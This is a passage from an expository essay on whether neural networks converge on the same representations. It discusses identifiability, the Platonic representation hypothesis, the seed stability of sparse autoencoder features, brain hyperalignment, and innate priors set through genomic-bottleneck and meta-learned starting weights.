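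The other 96% to 99% of neurons also contribute to each network's computation. Although they lack counterparts, the copies may still compute the same things, because two networks can contain the same information in different mixtures. Earlier research cited by Gurnee and colleagues found that networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces (sets of directions that can be combined) without learning the same individual directions.

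### Why data cannot choose the axes

A disentangled representation gives each independent hidden factor behind the data, such as the size or brightness of a disc, its own number. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data alone cannot determine which mixture of these factors to learn, so no method can be sure of finding a disentangled representation unless the method and the data both have suitable biases.

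Suppose that size s and brightness b both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and are independent. Now define two new quantities:

u = (s + b) / √2 and v = (b − s) / √2.

The variables u and v each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which in this case makes them independent, so they follow the same independent bell curves as s and b. A program could start from u and v, calculate s = (u − v)/√2 and b = (u + v)/√2, and draw the discs from those values. It would produce the same pictures equally often, so a learner that sees only the pictures cannot determine which pair of factors produced them. The choice still matters because raising the size by 1 changes both u and v by about 0.71.

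The new quantities are the old axes rotated by 45 degrees, and a round cloud of points looks the same after rotation. If the factors were uniformly distributed, the cloud would be a square, and the rotation would be visible. The theorem still holds in that case, because someone could stretch each factor so that it follows a bell curve, rotate the result, and then undo the stretching.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods designed to separate factors, seven sets of pictures and 50 random seeds. The seed and the training settings affected the result more than the choice of method. They could not reliably pick out the good networks without labels for the true factors.

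The theorem covers arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that real data may have structure that favours the right solution. Still, the result sets a limit on strict empiricism, because more data would not help a learner without biases. It is weaker support for nativism than it might seem, since the necessary bias could be quite general and need not involve any knowledge of discs.

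### Comparing neighbours instead of neurons

Rotation leaves the distances between points unchanged, so two networks can have the same geometry even if none of their neurons match. One way to compare geometry is to check whether items have the same nearest neighbours in both networks. For n items and k neighbours each, the score is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k,

where N(i) and N′(i) are the neighbours of item i in the two networks. Here is an example with five items, one neighbour each, and a single number for each item's representation:

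| Item | Network 1 | Nearest item | Network 2 | Nearest item | Same neighbour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | dog | 0 | dog | yes |
| dog | 1 | cat | 4 | wolf | no |
| wolf | 3 | dog | 5 | dog | yes |
| car | 10 | bus | 50 | bus | yes |
| bus | 12 | car | 53 | car | yes |

The score is 4/5, or 0.8. Unrelated networks would average k/(n − 1), which is 0.25 here.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues used this kind of comparison to support the Platonic representation hypothesis, their proposal that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They found that more capable vision and language networks tended to be more alike. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea behind the name, which is that pictures and texts are partial views of one underlying reality and better networks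 recover more of it.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons why similarity scores can rise without real convergence. Many similarity measures increase with the number of neurons in a layer, even for unrelated networks. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one network, so that "cat" might be paired with "bus", and repeated the whole comparison many times. If 0.20 was the highest score likely to arise by chance, a raw score of 0.30 was corrected to (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.125.

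After this correction, the convergence largely disappeared in measures of overall geometry but remained in measures of shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks come to place the same items close to each other.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the overall measures depend on exact distances, whereas the neighbour score does not. It proposes an overall measure that doesn't compare exact distances, which joins all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length and then counts the links that two networks share. Both networks in the table give the tree cat–dog–wolf–car–bus, so they score 1, although the gap between wolf and car is 7 in one and 45 in the other. Among real networks, agreement on this measure generally rose with capability,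 even after the correction.

The rise weakened when You and colleagues also required the distances to match. They multiplied each shared link by

w = exp(−|log d − log d′| / τ),

where d and d′ are its lengths in the two networks, adjusted for overall scale, and a smaller τ is stricter. At τ = 1, a link that is twice as long in one network still counts for half. At their strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, a difference of just 0.01% reduces its weight to 0.37. The lack of a trend at that setting is therefore unsurprising, and the results at more tolerant settings are more informative.

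Shared neighbours do not show what a representation stands for. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a state is active for wolves and also for some dogs at dusk, correlations cannot determine whether it represents wolves and is sometimes wrong, or represents "wolf or dog at dusk". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations cannot converge to the probabilities of events in the world, because those probabilities are not themselves a representation. Shared neighbours also do not show whether either network has a symbol-like code.

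Huh compared different kinds of network, but geometry also varies when only the seed changes. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* found significant differences between image-recognition networks, comparable in size to the effect of training them on different kinds of pictures. These differences came mainly from the arrangement of individual pictures rather than the positions of whole categories, and they were larger in later layers. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports consistency above 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the third layer of AlexNet.

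The image networks became less alike as they improved at their task, which seems to contradict Huh and colleagues. But networks early in training may be alike only because their activity still closely follows the pixels. Training can reduce this similarity, which comes from the input and the architecture, without making the finished networks unrelated. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in a small language model trained from four different random seeds, although one group of tokens developed differently in two of the runs.

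### When equal outputs fix the representation

In some cases, mathematics guarantees that two networks have equivalent representations. A language model typically calculates a vector f(x) for the context x and has a vector g(y) for each possible next token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Comparing y with a reference token y₀ gives

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

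Suppose a second network has vectors f′ and g′ of the same length but gives every token the same probability in every context. The left side is then the same for both networks, so the right sides must also be equal. With enough sufficiently different tokens, these equations determine f′(x) from f(x):

f′(x) = A f(x),

where the matrix A is the same for every context. Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues proved results of this kind, called linear identifiability, and *All or None* (2024) extends them to networks whose vectors differ in length.

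The matrix A can rotate or stretch the space, so individual neurons and nearest neighbours don't have to match between the two networks. But A is a linear map, so if a linear classifier can detect a feature in one network's vectors, another linear classifier can detect it in the other network's vectors. This argument applies only to the last vector before the output, so earlier layers could still work differently.

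It also requires identical outputs, which the PolyPythias networks do not have. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) examines networks whose outputs are only close. One of its proofs uses networks that become more and more certain of the same answer, which brings the divergence between their outputs towards zero. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and one network gives the first a probability of 99.9% while another gives it 99.99%. The KL divergence is only about 0.0014, but the difference in log probability between the two tokens is 6.9 in one network and 9.2 in the other. Almost identical predictions can therefore come from noticeably different vectors.

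### Sparse autoencoders

Training that favors sparse codes, which have few non-zero numbers, can favor one set of axes over its rotations. Suppose that in each picture of a disc, either size or brightness is zero. A disc with size 1 and brightness 0 needs one non-zero number on the original axes but two (0.71 and −0.71) on axes rotated by 45 degrees, so this training would favor the original axes.

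A sparse autoencoder applies this preference to a network that has already finished training. It is a separate small network that approximates the activity x of one layer as a sum,

x ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + fₘaₘ + c,

where each aᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, fᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current input, and c is a constant vector. The autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer has neurons, but uses only a few at a time. Some versions penalise total feature activity, while TopK versions keep only the k strongest features. Sparsity cannot solve every case. As *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, an autoencoder cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together without further assumptions.

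Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if the direction that detects it and the direction that reconstructs it each had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its partner's. On Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared between autoencoders with about 131,000 features each. On Pythia-160M, 42% were shared between autoencoders with about 33,000 each. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

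The language model was the same within each comparison, so the disagreement comes from the autoencoders used to measure its features. It cannot show whether retraining Llama would change its representations. *PhysSAE* (2026) tested these two sources of instability separately in networks trained to solve physical equations. Matched features from autoencoders trained with different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of where causal effects are concentrated stayed stable when the researchers retrained the physics networks.

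Paulo and Belrose conclude that these features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but not a complete list of what the network uses. Shared features were easier to interpret on average, though many unshared ones also had clear descriptions. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that autoencoders can produce plausible-looking features even from language models with random weights, so a clear description is weak evidence that a network uses a feature.

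### Making the features agree

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied in *Position* that better choices of architecture and training can make autoencoders much more consistent. Their TopK autoencoders reached a consistency of 0.80 on a language model. This figure is the average similarity of matched features, so it is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, which is the share of features that match. For example, five pairs with similarities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.55 average 0.80, but only three of them pass the threshold of 0.7.

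Song and colleagues also use a theorem about when sparse codes are unique. Suppose two autoencoders reconstruct the activity perfectly with at most k of their m features at a time, and different sparse codes always produce different activity. Then both must have the same features, apart from order and scale, provided the data include a particular set of

k × C(m, k)²

examples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from m. In their artificial test, m was 16 and k was 3, which gives 3 × 560² = 940,800 examples. They used only 50,000, but the TopK autoencoder still recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard one.

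Consistency is evidently possible with less data than the theorem requires. But the autoencoder in this test had the right number of features and the right k, which nobody knows for a language model. With thousands of features, the theorem would require an impossibly large dataset, and real autoencoders do not reconstruct activity perfectly. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK autoencoders were less stable than standard ones on language models, the opposite of the result on artificial data.

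The share of features that recur depends heavily on the autoencoder's settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK autoencoders at each of three values of k, the number of features active at once, on a language model with 70 million weights. With k = 64, 64% of features recurred in all three, compared with 56% for k = 128 and only 3% for k = 256. At k = 64, among features that clearly recurred or clearly did not, the share that recurred rose with longer training, from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. Features with many similar features nearby recurred more often than isolated ones, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be the most stable.

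*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found unique matches for fewer than 4% of features, counting only pairs in which each feature was the other's closest match. This rule alone probably doesn't explain the low figure, since Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same results with a looser matching method.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 to study the features that do not recur. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them or in almost none. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles. Removing stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable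 ones.

The unstable features differed between seeds but occupied much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders often find the same region of activity but represent it with different axes, as in the example of the disc. Some overlap would occur by chance because the subspace was large, at around 60% of the layer's effective dimensions. But the leading directions from one seed also described the unstable features from other seeds well.

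Gerasimov and colleagues then collected features from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates and used those that recurred most often to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it reconstructed GPT-2's activity almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder and had more stable features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead explores constraining the autoencoder's weights during training.

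Two matched features can have similar directions but different effects on the network's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends also testing whether removing each feature changes the output in the same way. In DINOv2, a vision network, more pairs passed this test in layer 11 than in layer 6.

It is less clear whether retrained language models share interpretable features. Lim and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues (2024) that found similar feature spaces in different language models, especially in the middle layers. To measure the effect of the language model's random seed, researchers would need to train several autoencoders on each of several retrained models. If features differed no more between models than between autoencoders on the same model, the differences could come from training the autoencoders rather than from the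 models.

### How much human brains differ

Human brains do not match neuron for neuron either. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) argue in *Hyperalignment* that brains share information but encode it in fine-scale patterns that differ from person to person. Their method computes a matrix for each person that converts their patterns of brain activity into a common space while preserving how different the patterns are from one another. This is similar to rotating one network's activity to match another's.

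The shared information can be hard to recover. In *Hyperalignment of motor cortical areas based on motor imagery during action observation*, people imagined lifting, knocking or throwing, and a classifier trained on other people's brain activity identified the action with a best accuracy of 38.75% when the researchers aligned the brains by anatomy and 47.5% when they used hyperalignment. Chance was 33.3%. These accuracies are the highest among many brain locations, so they have the same upward bias that Gröger and colleagues found when researchers report only the best pair of layers.

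People may also differ in the geometry itself. *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* points out that hyperalignment largely preserves each person's geometry, so it should help less with someone whose geometry is unusual.

Both brains and networks are more consistent at a coarser scale. Face-responsive regions appear in similar places in different people, and Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron's closest match in another GPT-2 tends to be at a similar depth. Researchers can record every neuron in a network, but brain scans average over many thousands of neurons at each point. Differences between people's brains also reflect their genes and experiences, whereas retrained networks share an architecture and nearly all their training data.

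## Starting from weights that already carry a bias

Retrained networks may agree with one another, but they all start from random weights, unlike a newborn's brain. Several researchers have therefore given networks a better starting point. Their experiments help distinguish a prior that speeds up learning from one that changes what the network learns.

### Too little room for a list of connections

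In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A colt walks within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador treats evolution as a learning process, an outer loop that runs over generations, with learning within one life as the inner loop. Training a network from random weights has to replace both loops, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" is as good a name for this training as "supervised learning".

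Whatever the outer loop learns has to fit into the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes.

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or at least 10¹⁴ synapses in total. At one bit per synapse, the low estimate in *Lost in translation*, specifying the brain's wiring would take about 17,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. A full list of connections would also have to identify the neuron at the other end of each synapse. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so the list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Only a very simple animal's genome could hold such a list, such as that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses.

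Like Elman's calculation, this one rules out only a genome that lists every connection individually. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. But the genome cannot specify an arbitrary wiring diagram, so any innate circuit must be regular enough to compress. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suspects that it is useful, because simple wiring rules are more likely to suit new situations. He points out that a lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours, so evolution could have given us a longer one. This is weak evidence that the limit is useful, since a longer genome need not contain more useful information.

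### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) built a working version of this idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. A small network represents the genome. It takes the labels of two neurons in a large network and outputs the weight of the connection between them. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, each label is ten bits long, and an input neuron's label encodes its pixel's position. Running the small network on every pair of connected neurons fills in the large network's weights.

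The method alternates between the two networks:

1. Train the large network briefly, starting from random weights.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it can.
3. Use the small network's output as the large network's new starting weights, and repeat.

The researchers ran 500 rounds for the digits. The small network has far too few adjustable numbers to memorise the large one, so the process favours weights that work well and also follow a compact rule. Guessing would give an accuracy of 10% on both of these tasks:

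| Task | Adjustable numbers in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy after training from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten classes | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digits, accuracy fell to chance, so the knowledge was in the arrangement of the weights. A network starting from the shuffled weights still learned much faster than one starting from ordinary random weights, which fits the earlier finding that the spread of random weights is itself a bias.

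In Elman's classification, these networks have innate representations, the kind that he and his co-authors rejected for the cortex. The experiment removes one reason for rejecting them, because a circuit can contain detailed knowledge without a gene for every synapse. It does not show that the human genome encodes such knowledge. The highest compression at which a network still performed well was about 3,500-fold, on a video game, whereas the human brain would need compression of several hundred thousand-fold. Shuvaev and colleagues expect larger networks to compress further, since the labels that identify neurons lengthen slowly as neurons are added. Ten binary digits can distinguish about 1,000 neurons, and 37 can distinguish 10¹¹. But the length of a wiring rule also depends on how intricate the wiring is. The method also differs from evolution, as its designers acknowledge, because it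 writes what the large network has learned back into the "genome", whereas animals do not pass on their learned synapses.

### Learning where to start

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, wanted starting weights that make a network good at learning. They based their approach on a symbolic program by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi, described in *One model for the learning of language* (2022). The program learns formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. It is Bayesian, meaning that it weighs how well a rule fits the examples against how probable the rule was beforehand, and it treats shorter rules as more probable. It can often find the right rule from ten examples or fewer, but it can take up to seven days to learn one language, and it cannot handle a large body of English.

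To transfer a preference for simple rules to a network, McCoy and Griffiths wrote a generator that builds languages from a few operations. Repeating AB end to end gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, while inserting each new AB inside the last gives AB, AABB, AAABBB. Languages that need fewer operations come up more often. The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network with memory cells, which learned to predict the next symbol in a string. Its training had two loops:

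1. Draw a language from the generator and make a temporary copy of the network.
2. In the inner loop, train the copy on between 10 and 200 strings from that language.
3. Test the copy on other strings from the same language.
4. In the outer loop, change the original network's starting weights in the direction that would have lowered the copy's test error. Then discard the copy and draw another language.

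With a single inner step, this amounts to

θ′ = θ − η∇L_train(θ), then θ ← θ − β∇L_test(θ′),

where θ are the starting weights, θ′ are the copy's weights after training, L is the error, and η and β are learning rates. The second slope is taken with respect to θ, so it measures how the starting point affects the result of learning.

For example, suppose a network has a single weight that should be 1 in half of the tasks and 3 in the other half, and one inner step moves it halfway to its target. From a start of 10, one step reaches 5.5 or 6.5, with squared errors of 20.25 and 12.25. From a start of 2, it reaches 1.5 or 2.5, and the squared error is 0.25 in both cases. The outer loop therefore moves the starting weight towards 2, even though 2 is not the target in any task.

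After the network had trained on 25,000 languages, McCoy and Griffiths tested it on 56 new ones. It learned them from nearly as few examples as the Bayesian program, while the same network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. Mixing the strings from all 25,000 languages into one ordinary training set worked much less well, so exposure to the languages does not by itself explain the gain.

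They then trained both networks on English that parents had spoken to their children. The formal languages had at most ten symbols and the English had 17,096 words, so the input and output layers had to start from random weights again. They scored the networks by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the network's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

| Hidden units | English used for training | Random start | Meta-trained start |
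|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | all 8.5 million words | 19.75 | 19.67 |
| 1,024 | half | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| 64 | one thirty-second | 57.4 | 51.2 |

The last row shows the largest improvement they found. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on this work, argues that the simulations do not show rapid learning of English. These figures support that objection, because the large network still does much worse with the better start and half the words than with a random start and all the words.

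### A preference for simplicity, or a counter?

Researchers also disagree about what the outer loop put into the weights. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes starting weights found in this way as a learned prior. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) objects that a Bayesian prior is a distribution over hypotheses that keeps influencing the learner as data arrive, whereas a starting point is a single hypothesis that training can leave behind. A favourable starting point still counts as an inductive bias under the broader definition, but if the objection is right, the bias should wear off with training, which can be tested.

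McCoy and Griffiths trained their network for only 6 to 15 passes on each new language when it had 10 or 100 strings to learn from. Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes with one of the published networks. Its error on the training strings kept falling while its error on new strings rose, most clearly where few of the test strings had appeared in training. They also questioned the original score, which checks only the 25 most frequent strings of a language. On the language AB, AABB, AAABBB, the network had a perfect score after training on 1,000 strings, the longest of which had 16 As. It ended strings at the right place up to 38 As, but always stopped too early on longer ones. Training on a hundred times as much data raised the limit only to 45 As, while the Bayesian program's rule has no limit.

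Even so, after training on ten strings with at most four As, the network correctly ended strings with up to 51 As. Its starting weights led to an approximate counter, which is less than a rule but much more than memory for examples.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, think that the outer loop of meta-training gives the network a counter. They meta-trained LSTMs on 5,000 languages, favouring simple languages in some runs and complex ones in others. If the networks had absorbed a preference for simplicity, the first group should have learned new languages better, but there was no clear difference. Meta-training on a single language helped just as much if that language required something like counting. Languages that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can handle gave little benefit. GRUs, a similar design that cannot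 learn to count in the same way, gained nothing from meta-training.

Goodale and colleagues did not look for a counter in the hidden layers, so they inferred the mechanism from behaviour alone. Their "single language" was also more varied than it sounds, because they reassigned its symbols at random in every episode so that no symbol could become tied to one role, as in Li and Webb's experiments. But when they compared simple and complex languages, they changed the preference that was supposedly being transferred and found no effect, which is good evidence against the original account.

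### Brackets before English

Formal languages can also help without the two loops. Hu, Petty and colleagues (*Between Circuits and Chomsky*, 2025) trained transformers on strings of brackets and then on ordinary text. The most useful language had 64 kinds of bracket. Every bracket had to close, but pairs could cross, as in "( [ ) ]". For a model with 160 million weights, 500 steps on these strings lowered later error on English more than 500 extra steps on English did. A model with a billion weights needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same error as one trained on text alone.

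Training first on random strings made the model worse than no preparation, so the benefit depends on what the strings contain, not just on training the weights beforehand. A language in which the second half of each string copies the first did not lower the error on English. Training on too many brackets also harmed the model. But all four formal languages that the researchers tried made the model better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, whereas the extra English did not.

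None of these strings contains an English word, so the model must have carried over something about structure. Hu and colleagues identified the attention heads that mattered most for the brackets and removed the other heads after the model had learned English. The remaining heads did better on grammar tests than the same number of heads chosen at random. The bracket training had influenced which parts of the network later handled grammar, although a network without that training might develop an equivalent mechanism in other parts.

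### Is pre-training the network's evolution?

Language models go through pre-training on huge amounts of text before any training for particular uses. People who defend the amount of text sometimes compare pre-training to evolution. They are right that a child does not start from nothing, so comparing the number of words a child hears with the number a randomly initialised network needs leaves out whatever evolution contributed to the child.

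The analogy is much weaker for how the result reaches the learner. Pre-training passes on every weight. Stored at 16 bits per weight, Llama-3.1 70B takes up about 1.1 × 10¹² bits, nearly 190 times the capacity of the human genome, which also has to specify the rest of the body. That much capacity can carry individual facts and whole sentences as well as general rules.

Evolution and pre-training also differ in their data. McCoy and Griffiths point out that nobody is born knowing a particular language, whereas a pre-trained model has already learned English. Language did not exist for most of the roughly 500 million years since the first vertebrates, so it could not have shaped evolution during that time. Evolution also provides very little feedback, because selection depends on how many offspring an animal leaves, while training corrects a language model on every token.

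Evolution and pre-training also select for different things. Each of the methods above resembles evolution in some respects and not in others:

| Process | What it passes on | What it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | a genome | survival and reproduction, including the effects of learning |
| Ordinary pre-training | all the weights | prediction of the training text |
| Genomic bottleneck | a small network | performance before learning |
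| McCoy and Griffiths's two loops | all the weights | performance after brief learning |
| Brackets before English | all the weights | prediction of brackets |

The generator that McCoy and Griffiths used fits in a 21-kilobyte file, or about 170,000 bits, which a genome could easily hold. But a brain would then have to run something like the training during development. The waves of activity that cross the retina before birth might be an example. No one knows whether anything comparable prepares infants for language.

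### A different representation, or the same one sooner

When a task has only one solution, better starting weights can only reduce the number of training steps. When it has many, as with the two-weight network described at the beginning, the starting weights also influence which solution gradient descent finds. A prior in the starting weights should therefore matter most when several solutions fit the data.

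The genomic-bottleneck experiments contain examples of both. On photographs, the generated networks started at a higher accuracy and then improved along the same curve as randomly initialised ones, as if they had skipped the first part of training. On digits, the generated network's features resembled the striped patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to, while an ordinary network's features looked more like templates for particular digits.

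The clearest difference appeared in a simulated cheetah that earned rewards for moving forward. Starting from random weights, it often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back. With generated weights, it ran normally. Both ways of moving earned similar rewards under normal gravity, so the reward did not determine which one the network learned. When Shuvaev and colleagues increased gravity by 50%, the runners adapted much faster than cheetahs that started with a full set of trained weights. The preference for running probably comes from the repeated compression, which rules out intricate solutions. However, there were only four training runs.

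English is a weaker example. Most of McCoy and Griffiths's grammar tests showed little difference between the two sets of starting weights, but the meta-trained network was better at handling deeply nested sentences, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Its advantage on one set of plausible sentences disappeared when the researchers left out the nested ones (73.3% correct, compared with 73.2%). Parents rarely use such sentences with children, so the training data provided little evidence of how a network should treat them.

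A prior can therefore change which representation a network reaches, but one that exists only in the starting weights is easy to lose. The network that Well and colleagues trained for longer moved away from its good solution after a few dozen passes through at most 100 strings. Newly hatched chicks, by contrast, kept their expectation about hidden objects through thousands of contrary events. If that expectation is as resistant as it appears, favourable initial synapses are not enough to explain it, and something must also limit how far experience can change them.
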